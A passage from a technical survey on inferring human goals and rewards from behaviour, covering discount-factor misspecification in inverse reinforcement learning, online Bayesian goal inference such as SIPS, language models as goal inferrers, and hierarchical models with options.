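| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Even a horizon of one step was enough to reach the goal every time, and a horizon of six steps gave most of the benefit with about a fifth of the training time of the longest horizon. However, there were only three test cases, and the comparison is not quite equal because the learners with short horizons were also given the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, while the learner with a horizon of 45 was given only the colour of the cell it was in.

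A planner that looks six steps ahead cannot find a goal twenty steps away unless rewards along the way guide it. MacGlashan and Littman found that the reward function learned with a horizon of 6 sloped smoothly up towards the goal, much like the expert's value function, although the expert's real rewards changed abruptly from cell to cell. With a horizon of 1, a reward function that copies the value function can reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly. The learned reward function treats progress towards the goal as desirable in itself. This helps a planner with a short horizon navigate, but it misrepresents what the expert wants, just as it would be wrong to claim that the student loves studying.

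A short horizon may also have a statistical advantage. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ below the true value $\gamma_0$ can give better results when demonstrations are scarce. They call the horizon used in learning the effective horizon. Their main theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy is than the expert's, when both are judged by the true rewards and the true discount factor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

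$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from estimating rewards from limited data. It grows with $\hat\gamma$, because a longer horizon allows more candidate policies and so more overfitting. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$ should therefore be best.

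The bound is too loose to locate the best $\hat\gamma$. If $\gamma_0$ is 0.99 and $\hat\gamma$ is 0.9, the second term alone allows a loss of $90R_{\max}$, and the most any policy can earn is $100R_{\max}$. The paper is also inconsistent about the first term, which shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$ in the main text but grows with $\sqrt{N}$ in the appendix's derivation. The argument that a short horizon leaves few candidate policies works only if the same actions are best in the short run under all the candidate reward functions. Otherwise, a learner with $\hat\gamma = 0$ can fit any deterministic policy by rewarding whatever the expert did.

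The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids of 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 squares with a few rewarded goals, and two were worlds in which the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and non-linearly in the other. For each of ten environments per task, they drew 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99 and learned a reward function with each from 80% of the demonstrated state-action pairs. They then kept the discount factor whose policy disagreed with the expert's action least often on the remaining 20%.

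For both IRL algorithms tested, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. A discount factor chosen by cross-validation did almost as well as one chosen with access to the expert's action in every state. With very few demonstrations, the best discount factor was high, apparently because the learner had to plan ahead to work out what to do in states it had never seen. It fell sharply as data increased and later rose again, so scarcer data did not always favour a shorter horizon. The tasks were also small. If each move is to an adjacent square, the far corner of the smaller grid is only 18 moves away, and a discount factor of 0.9 still gives a goal there 15% of its full weight, but it would give a goal hundreds of steps away practically none.

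The theorem and the experiments both concern imitation. They evaluate the learner's policy but don't compare its inferred rewards with the true ones, which can be very different even when the learner predicts every choice correctly. In the three-state example, a learner with $\hat\gamma = 0$ predicts the student's choices perfectly by valuing studying at 1.7, and cross-validation on her actions would not reveal the error.

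### Inferring with the wrong discount factor

The learner that Xu and colleagues study infers a reward function with a short horizon and then acts on it with the same horizon, so the two errors partly cancel. Skalse and Abate (2023) examine the inferred reward function on its own. They consider learners whose behavioural model, such as the Boltzmann rule, is unaffected by potential shaping. If such a learner assumes the wrong discount factor, even unlimited data cannot guarantee that it infers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. A wrong value of $\beta$, however, does not change the ranking of policies.

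Suppose the three-state student's reward for studying is −3 instead of −1. The total value of studying is then −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, so she usually rests. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5, and sets the rewards for resting and skipping the exam to 0, infers a reward of 3 for the exam and −0.3 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.8 for studying. It copies her correctly as long as it also plans with 0.5. But if an assistant uses these inferred rewards with her real discount factor of 0.9, it calculates the total value of studying as −1.8 + 2.7 = 0.9 and urges her to study when she would be better off resting.

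The 2023 paper supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, but left the question open. The 2024 paper measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. For the discount factor, the reason follows from the shaping formula. A learner that assumes $\hat\gamma$ cannot tell a reward function $R$ from $R + \hat\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Under the true discount factor $\gamma$, shaping cancels only $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ of this, which leaves

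$$R + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The leftover term is a bonus for reaching states with a high potential. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, a state with a potential of 1,000 gets a bonus of 10, which in the student's case would outweigh everything she cares about. A potential of −1,000 fits the behaviour just as well and leaves a penalty of 10. As the potentials grow in magnitude, the distance between the two resulting reward functions approaches 1, so at least one of them must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward function.

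That worst case requires a learner that can choose enormous potentials, which a learner that fixes the rewards for resting and skipping at 0 cannot do. In the three-state example, such a learner's error in the reward for studying is the true discount factor minus the assumed one, times the value of the exam. The student dislikes studying by 1, so she seems to enjoy it if the assumed discount factor is too low by more than 1 divided by the value of the exam. That threshold is about 0.33 if the exam is worth 3, and 0.05 if it is worth 20. The more someone has at stake in the distant future, the more accurate the learner's assumed discount factor has to be.

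Skalse and Abate also find that the discount factor does no harm if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, because the best policy is then the same for every discount factor. This would cover someone who wants a single thing and is indifferent to everything along the way. It doesn't cover a student who dislikes studying, or anyone else who makes a sacrifice for a goal, because the sacrifice adds a second, negative reward.

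### Choosing a horizon and reporting its effect

How to choose the discount factor depends on what the reward function is for. If a system only has to predict or copy behaviour in a familiar environment, cross-validation is a sensible method, and a value that is too low may do no harm. The system should then use the reward function only with that discount factor, and nobody should read the reward function as a description of what the person wants.

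The designer of a system that is meant to help can start by writing down how long a step lasts and how far away the most distant plausible goal is, then computing the weight that the assumed discount factor gives to a reward at that distance. If the weight is close to zero, the discount factor rules out the goal before the learner receives any data. A fixed horizon has to extend at least as far as the goal, or the model has to include a value for the state at the end of the horizon.

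The next step is to look for evidence about the discount factor beyond overall fit. Choices made at widely different times before the same deadline are useful, as are choices in a second environment that offers another route to the same result. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to give the learner a range of values than a single one. A Bayesian learner can put a prior on $\gamma$ and infer it jointly with the rewards, but the data may not narrow it down. In the three-state example, with the rewards for resting and skipping set to 0, every value of $\gamma$ fits the student's choices equally well if the reward for studying is chosen to match. If the learner starts with a flat prior over that reward, its posterior over $\gamma$ is identical to its prior.

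The designer should then refit the model across the whole range and report how the conclusions change. The results for the student whose real discount factor is 0.9 are below.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of studying | Predicted chance that she studies if the notes would prepare her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
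| 0.99 | −1.27 | 0.22 |

Every row fits her observed choices perfectly. The useful figure to report is the discount factor at which the advice reverses, here about 0.57. If nobody who knows the student thinks her discount factor could be that low, the conclusion that she dislikes studying is fairly safe, though how much she dislikes it is uncertain. If the plausible range includes 0.57, the learner cannot infer whether she would want the notes.

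Some predictions do not depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain forecasts about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. A system that needs only such a forecast does not have to estimate $\gamma$, so it is useful to check for this first.

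## Updating beliefs about the goal as a plan unfolds

The calculations so far could wait until the record was complete. A system that is meant to help someone while she is still acting has to form a belief about her goal from her first few actions and revise it after each new one. Researchers call this online goal inference. The basic procedure is short:

1. List the candidate goals and give each one a prior probability.
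2. For each goal, plan from the current state, to find out how good every available action would be for someone with that goal.
3. When the person acts, use the behavioural model to compute the probability of her action under each goal.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by that number, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2 in the new state, with the updated probabilities as the prior.

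In symbols, the probability of goal $g$ after the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$P_t(g) = \frac{P_{t-1}(g)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P_{t-1}(g')\,P(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

Updating beliefs about the goal after each action gives the same final answer as applying Bayes' rule to the whole record at once. It also gives an answer at every earlier step, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it.

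### A corridor with a fork

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor. Goals A and B are to the east, and the routes to them are the same for the first six steps, after which the corridor forks. Goal C is to the west. Each step gives her a reward of −1, she follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, and the observer initially assigns each goal a probability of 1/3.

If she wants A or B, a step west reduces her total reward by 2 compared with a step east, because she has to take the step and then undo it. She therefore steps east with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If she wants C, she steps east with probability 0.12. Each step east multiplies the odds of A or B against C by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

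| What the observer has seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One step east | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Two steps east | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| Six steps east | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000003 |
| One step into A's branch | 0.88 | 0.12 | under 0.000001 |

Two steps are enough to practically exclude C, but after all six, A and B are still equally likely. The first step past the fork then makes one more likely than the other. The student's evenings before the exam are like the shared part of the corridor.

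### One wrong plan and many wrong steps

Now suppose the woman wants C but planned badly, choosing the wrong direction once and then walking six steps east. The Boltzmann rule treats these steps as six separate slips, each with probability 0.12, so the probability of all six is about 3 in a million if she wants C and 0.47 if she wants A. The observer wrongly becomes almost certain that she doesn't want C because of a single mistake.

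An observer could instead assume that she chooses a direction once, picks the right one with probability 0.95, and then sticks to it. The six steps then count as one observation, with probability 0.95 under A or B and 0.05 under C. C's probability is about 0.026, more than 8,000 times as high as before. Lowering $\beta$ is not a good substitute. At $\beta = 0.5$, each step still multiplies the odds against C by 2.7, so a long enough walk produces the same false certainty, and the step past the fork now splits the probability between A and B by only 0.73 to 0.27.

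Treating each step as independent also makes the observer slow to recover. If she notices her mistake and turns around, each step west cancels one step east, so C becomes as probable as A and B only when she is back where she started. If the observer instead assumes that she made a new choice when she turned, again with a 0.95 chance of being right, all three goals become equally probable at her first step back. This is because a right choice followed by a wrong one, which A or B would require, is as probable as a wrong choice followed by a right one, which C would require. This assumes that she was as likely to reconsider a right choice as a wrong one. If people mostly turn around after mistakes, C should already be more probable than A or B at that first step.

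### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They assume that people carry out each plan without slips, but make mistakes because they plan only a little way ahead.

The simulated person in their model first draws a random search budget, the number of states she will examine before she stops planning. This budget averages about 40 with the settings used in the main experiments. She then searches with a randomised version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm that first examines states with a low estimated total cost $f(s,g)$, the cost of reaching $s$ plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal $g$. The randomised version picks each next state with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$,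 where $\gamma$ measures how erratic the search is and is not a discount factor. When the budget runs out, she follows the partial plan to the last state she picked. She plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer can't consider every plan the agent might have made, so SIPS uses a sample of hypotheses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal could have made.

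1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior, and give every particle the same weight.
2. Extend the plans. If a particle's plan already covers the current moment, leave it alone. If not, run the limited planner from the particle's current state and add the result to the plan.
3. Reweight the particles. Each plan predicts the next state, and the particle's weight is multiplied by the probability of the actual observation given that prediction. An allowance for noisy observations can keep a particle alive after a small mismatch.
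4. If a few particles have most of the weight, resample by drawing a new set in proportion to the weights. This copies the good hypotheses and removes the bad ones.
5. Optionally, change some particles, either by giving them a goal close to where the person is now or by replanning from the point where their path left hers. This can bring back a goal that the observer dropped too early.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal. A particle in which the woman wants C and planned badly would need only one unlikely plan to explain all six steps. The algorithm also saves computation by calling the planner only for particles whose plans have run out, without solving the whole problem for every goal.

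Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two forms of Bayesian IRL, both of which compute a Boltzmann policy for each goal. The ordinary form updated its values for randomly sampled states, up to 250,000 times. The "oracle" form received the test trajectories in advance and concentrated its updates on the states in them. It could not work online, but it shows how the Boltzmann rule performs when computation is less of an obstacle. They tested the methods in four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger, mazes in which keys open the doors to coloured gems, lettered blocks that spell a word, and an intruder attacking computer servers.

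| Domain | Method | True goal ranked first, ¼ of the way | True goal ranked first, ¾ of the way | Average probability of true goal, ¾ of the way | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals, 125 states) | SIPS | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 2.55 |
| | Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| | Oracle | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Keys and gems (3 goals, about 10⁵ states) | SIPS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
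| | Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 154 |
| | Oracle | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 7.01 |
| Block Words (5 goals, about 10⁵ states) | SIPS | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4.15 |
| | Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 63.6 |
| | Oracle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 2.12 |
| Intrusion (20 goals, about 10³⁰ states) | SIPS | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 28.0 |
| | Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,069 |
| | Oracle | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 6.00 |

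SIPS easily beat the ordinary Bayesian IRL baseline in the three larger domains, where the baseline's value estimates mostly did not converge. In the taxi domain, which has only 125 states, both the ordinary and oracle forms of Bayesian IRL did better than SIPS by the end. The oracle also ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did at the three-quarter mark in all four domains. SIPS did better than the oracle on the probability it gave the true goal. In the intrusion domain, the oracle always ranked the true goal first by the three-quarter mark but gave it an average probability of only 0.53.

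This underconfidence is the opposite of the false certainty in the corridor, and it is probably due partly to the baselines' settings, which were a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reliability of 1. With these settings, when the goal is ten steps away, a step in the right direction has a Q-value only about 0.07 higher than a step in the wrong one, compared with 2 in the corridor, so each step provides very little evidence. A higher reliability might have narrowed the gap.

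The mazes provide better evidence for modelling plans. In one of them, an agent that wanted the blue gem picked up a key, set off, and had to go back for a second key. SIPS at first favoured the yellow gem and switched to blue when the agent turned back, as did the eight people who watched the same trajectory. The oracle still gave yellow a high probability, because the Boltzmann rule treats undoing earlier steps as a few more random errors. Across ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, the average human judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the oracle. SIPS could also infer the goal of an agent that used its only key on the wrong door and could no longer reach the gem.

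SIPS had an advantage in the main comparison because the inefficient trajectories came from the same planning model it assumes. On trajectories produced by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark 79% of the time in the mazes and 73% in Block Words. On Block Words trajectories from simulated planners that estimated distance much more crudely, it did so 43% of the time.

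### Goals that are not on the list

Both SIPS and the basic procedure need a list of candidate goals. If the true goal is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the wrong goals receive the probability that the true one should have had. Listing every possible goal is impractical because the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, let the observations suggest the candidates. They used a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. After each move, a simple statistical model of spelling completes the partial word on the table. If someone stacks *i* on *n* and *k*, it may propose *pink*. The algorithm then asks how well a planner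 with that goal would explain all the moves so far, and gives the new candidate the weight

$$\frac{P(g, \pi_{1:t}, s_{0:t}, a_{1:t})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The numerator is the joint probability of the goal $g$, the plans $\pi$ that lead to it, and the observed states and actions. The denominator is the probability that the spelling model would propose $g$, and dividing by it stops a word from gaining weight just because the model proposes it often. Each new move changes the weights of the older candidates, and resampling keeps the number of candidates small. If the next move puts *t* on top of *p*, *pink* loses most of its weight, since someone spelling *pink* would have no reason to cover the *p*.

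One hundred people played the same game, each watching 8 of the 16 scenarios and typing guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the distribution of guesses overlapped with each model's, where 1 is a perfect match. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference over every word scored 0.31, and the spelling model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The overlap between two halves of the human sample was only 0.44. The differences between the models are small, but the combined method did clearly better than spelling alone in the scenarios like *pink*, where a likely completion would have been an irrational goal.

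In some scenarios designed to mislead, the first few moves seemed to be spelling one word but were only clearing the way for another. Eight moves into one of these, both the participants and the combined model still gave high weight to *atom* and *custom*, which the early moves had suggested. When the model tracked more candidate words, it dropped such guesses sooner than people did. The method also depends on knowing which subgoals usually go together, which is easy to learn for letters in English words but much harder for what people do in the first month of a five-year plan.

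### Thousands of destinations

A neural network can learn to infer goals from past examples, without planning for each goal. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained one on a campus map with 3,185 locations, any of which could be the destination. The network combines a partial route with the layout of the map and passes the result through three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The data came from 100 simulated walkers, who each had habitual destinations, made 1,000 trips and always took the shortest path.

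The test used the Brier score, $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability given to destination $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the true destination and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0, spreading the probability evenly over the destinations on this map scores almost 1, and putting it all on the wrong destination scores 2.

| Share of the route seen | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
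| HiVAE | 0.1042 | 0.1036 | 0.1023 | 0.1023 |
| Bayesian model using the current route only | 0.9555 | 0.9117 | 0.7400 | 0.4204 |
| ToMNet, an earlier neural network | 0.8583 | 0.7453 | 0.7215 | 0.7176 |

A score of 0.10 is very good, equal to that of a forecaster who is certain every time and wrong on one trip in twenty. The score hardly changes between 25% and 95% of the route, even though someone on a shortest path has almost arrived by the 95% mark. The network therefore has nearly all the information it uses to predict the destination within the first quarter of the trip.

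Doering and colleagues attribute the network's performance to what it has learned about past preferences. They also report that it treats all walkers identically, so it can only have learned the habits of the population, not those of each individual. They tested whether a walker passing close to a place she rarely visits would cause a wrong prediction, and it did not. However, the walker in this test was always heading to her favourite destination, so a system that ignored the route and predicted the usual place could also pass. In another test, the walkers' preferences changed and the scores moved by about 0.03. Doering and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement, but their table shows a slight deterioration. The results are preliminary and involved no real pedestrians.

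*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a more typical pattern. A related network picked the right goal 36% of the time after half the path and 56% after all of it. The second figure is low considering that the full path includes the goal. The network averages over every step, so the last step has little influence.

### Language models as goal inferrers

Language models contain a lot of information about what people tend to want, so they are an obvious source of candidate goals, but they are less reliable at updating beliefs about the goal as more actions are observed. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard planning problems with an average of about 14 candidate goals, showing them between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. The comparison method counts landmarks, which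 are actions that every plan for a goal must include, and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, so the table also gives precision, which penalises naming several goals.

| Method | Correct at 10% | At 30% | At 100% | Precision at 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
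| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, seems to beat the landmark method on sparse evidence, but by naming almost five goals at a time. GPT-4o did no better with the full plan than with a tenth of it. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, did worse with 30% of the plan than with 10%. It cut the number of goals it named from 4.6 to 2.0 and often dropped the right one.

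The ranking may reflect reasoning effort more than ability. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly six to nine times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4, and the prompt required scores before any explanation. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reasoning first would help. The observed actions were also random samples from the whole plan, so a 10% sample could include the final move. Someone watching a plan unfold sees only its opening, which may be less informative.

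One remedy is to do the updating outside the language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to estimate how probable each action is under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code. In the first test, someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds that it is closed, and goes back to a Chinese one. The natural conclusion is that she likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. With GPT-4o and 20 hypotheses, the combined method gave this conclusion a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o judged the hypotheses directly. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that she preferred Chinese food, the option she ended up with.

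In a second test, a woman ate something other than her favourite food on three occasions out of four, because of illness or a lack of choice. GPT-4o alone assigned a probability of 0.62 to her liking plain or comfort food and only 0.05 to her real preferences, Thai and Indian food. The combined method assigned 0.37 to her real preferences. It did better because an action that someone would take whatever their preferences doesn't change the odds. On a benchmark about people looking for things in a flat, the combined method with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. These are old models, and the advantage was larger for weaker ones, so it may shrink as models improve.

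Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, went further by having a language model write the planning problem itself, including the rules of the environment and the person's possible goals and beliefs. An extended version of SIPS then did the inference. On four measures from two established psychology tasks, its answers had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with human judgements. When the language model did the inference from the same written problem, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. OpenAI's o3, working alone, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 and slightly outperformed the combined system on one of the four measures. It also did so on two of the five key-and-gem tasks. These results measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong about a goal.

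There is little evidence from live interaction. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict what a human partner would do under each possible goal and compare the prediction with what the partner did. A robot with this component finished a joint building task in fewer steps than one without it, but only five people took part.

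### When to withhold an early inference

When the leading candidate goals would have produced the same actions, a system should not name a goal or act on one, though it can keep updating its probabilities. After six steps in the corridor, for example, the observer has overwhelming evidence against C but none that favours A over B. The observer can check for this by comparing the current odds between the two leading goals with their prior odds. If the odds have not changed, any preference between the goals comes from the prior. A system like HiVAE needs a similar comparison with a forecast based on habits alone.

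A system inferring a person's goal should update its beliefs cautiously when many of the person's actions may come from one decision. The number of times the person could have been expected to reconsider is then a better measure of the evidence than the number of steps. The system should be equally cautious about early actions that could be preparation for something else, as the misleading Block Words scenarios show. Keeping a few unlikely goals under consideration makes it easier to recover from a wrong inference.

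A poor fit to every candidate goal is another reason to wait. Someone heading for A, B or C would take about two wrong steps in twenty. A woman pacing up and down takes ten, and after twenty steps the probabilities are back at 1/3 each. The observer would seem to know nothing about her goal, although it has good evidence that she isn't heading for any of the three. A system that reports only the relative probabilities would miss this, so it should also check how probable her actions are under the best candidate.

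The decision to commit to one goal is probably best made outside a language model. In one problem that Gusmão and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed the possible goals to four after seeing 30% of the actions, but then settled on a wrong one. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) found a similar tendency in a small model solving visual puzzles, which often decided before it had enough evidence.

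How long a system should wait depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how soon the next fork comes. In the corridor, a second step into A's branch raises A's probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the system loses very little by waiting. The student's fork may be months away, but until then a system can ask her about her goal or offer help that is useful whichever goal she has.

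## Modelling goals, subgoals and skills on several timescales

In the corridor, the observer made better inferences by treating six steps as the result of one decision. A plan that takes months involves decisions on several timescales. A student who wants a good degree decides to work through a textbook this term, decides to read chapter 4 tonight, and decides every few minutes whether to keep reading. A hierarchical model represents each timescale at its own level.

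### A model with three levels

Let $g_t$ be the student's goal at time $t$, $z_t$ her subgoal (an intermediate state that she pursues because it serves the goal) and $a_t$ her action. The goal rarely changes. The subgoal depends on the goal and changes more often, and the action depends on the subgoal and the state. Leaving out the transition probabilities as before, the joint probability of a whole history is

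$$P(g_{1:T}, z_{1:T}, a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\,P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, g_t, s_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, z_t)$$

At $t=1$, the first two factors are simply priors. The observer sees only states and actions, so it keeps a belief $b_t(g,z)$ over pairs of a goal and a subgoal, and updates it after each action:

$$b_t(g,z) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, z) \sum_{g',z'} P(g \mid g')\,P(z \mid z', g, s_t)\,b_{t-1}(g',z')$$

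The sum predicts her current goal and subgoal from what she was probably pursuing a step earlier. The factor in front of the sum weights each pair by how well that pair explains her latest action. Adding $b_t(g,z)$ over the subgoals gives the probability of each goal.

The bottom level is a behavioural model, such as the Boltzmann rule, which has to plan only as far as the next subgoal. The middle level groups actions. Because subgoals tend to persist, the model treats one odd action as a probable slip and several in a row as a probable change of subgoal. The top level connects subgoals that may be months apart.

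The formula for the action includes the subgoal but not the goal, so once the observer knows the subgoal, the student's actions contain no further information about her goal. This limits how much the observer can infer from one stretch of behaviour. Suppose the student wants either a good exam result or a research career, and picks each new subgoal with the following probabilities.

| Subgoal | If she wants the exam result | If she wants a research career |
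|---|---|---|
| Work through the textbook | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Practise past papers | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Read journal articles | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Whatever her goal, she opens the textbook on 90% of evenings while she is working through it and on 10% of other evenings. If the two goals start out equally likely, one evening with the textbook raises the odds in favour of the exam to 0.58/0.34, or 1.7. Fourteen such evenings raise them only to 2.0, which is the most they can reach (0.60/0.30) while the same subgoal lasts. A learner that assumed she chose a new subgoal every evening would multiply the odds by 1.7 fourteen times and reach about 1,800 to 1.

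If she then finishes the textbook and turns to past papers, the odds rise by a factor of 0.35/0.05 = 7, to 14 to 1, as soon as it is clear what she is doing, so this one change of subgoal gives more evidence than the whole fortnight before it.

This example assumes that the student's subgoal lasted for the whole fortnight and that her goal stayed the same while she moved from one subgoal to the next. More generally, timescale separation is the assumption that goals change much more slowly than subgoals, and subgoals more slowly than actions, so that a learner can infer each separately. If the student changes her goal with probability 1/300 per evening and her subgoal with probability 1/15, they last 300 and 15 evenings on average. The learner can hold the goal fixed while it infers the current subgoal, then treat each subgoal as one observation about the goal, which gives it about 20 observations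 in 300 evenings.

Separating the timescales also saves computation. With 10 goals and 20 subgoals, there are 200 possible pairs, so calculating the update directly takes 200 × 200 = 40,000 terms. Holding the goal fixed reduces this to 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000. But the inference can be less accurate if the goal doesn't stay fixed, for example if a setback makes a person change her goal and her subgoal in the same week.

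### Skills as shortcuts in planning

A person's behaviour can also have levels because she relies on practised skills. The driver who stays on the old road even though the bypass is faster is using an option. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) extended Bayesian IRL to people who plan with options, in a method called Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical RL (BIHRL).

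Formally, an option consists of a policy to follow, a set of states in which the person can start it, and a probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action counts as an option that stops after one step. The person chooses among her options by the Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi(o \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^{\odot}(s,o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta Q^{\odot}(s,o')}}$$

Here $Q^{\odot}$ is the return she can expect if she keeps choosing in the same error-prone way, whereas $Q^*$ assumes that she acts perfectly afterwards. A practised route can therefore have a higher $Q^{\odot}$ than a shorter one that she would have to work out turn by turn, because she could make a mistake at each turn.

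The observer sees the turns but not the options. Three moves north could be three decisions or one. BIHRL therefore adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced the observed actions:

$$P(\mathcal{T}_a \mid \theta, \omega, \beta) = \sum_i P(\mathcal{T}_a \mid \mathcal{T}_{o,i}) \prod_k \pi(o_{ik} \mid s_{ik})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_a$ is the observed sequence of states and actions, $\mathcal{T}_{o,i}$ is the $i$-th possible sequence of options, $\theta$ is the reward function and $\omega$ is the person's set of options. As before, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over reward functions.

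Cundy and Filan's running example is a taxi driver on a 5-by-5 grid with four landmarks, R, G, B and Y. The driver gets −1 for each move, −10 for trying to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place and +20 for a successful delivery. Up to five cells carry no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys the road, and the learner has to infer which ones. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million possible reward functions, but they seem to count each ordering of the same penalty-free cells separately. If order is ignored, there are 68,406.

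The driver works in the cell to the right of B and knows the way there well. To take a passenger to B, she drives to her workplace and then goes one cell west, even when a more direct route exists. A learner that models single moves but not options could explain the detour by inferring free cells near her workplace. Suppose the detour's total reward is 2 lower than the direct route's, and the routes split at a junction with two exits. At $\beta = 0.8$, the learner gives the exit to the detour a probability of 0.17 under the true rewards, but 0.5 under a reward function with two free cells that make the routes equally good. Five such trips favour the false reward function by a factor of about 230, and the factor grows with every further trip.

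Cundy and Filan found this pattern in simulation. When BIHRL was given the driver's options, it continued to assign high probability to the true reward function as the number of observed trips grew, while the probability that ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned to it fell toward zero.

They then tested BIHRL without giving it the options. Its prior allowed any set of up to three options, each of which took the driver to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, BIHRL assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with under 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. This is an impressive result for so little data, but BIHRL was given the true value of $\beta$ and had only 697 option sets to consider, whereas a real driver's habits could not be listed so neatly.

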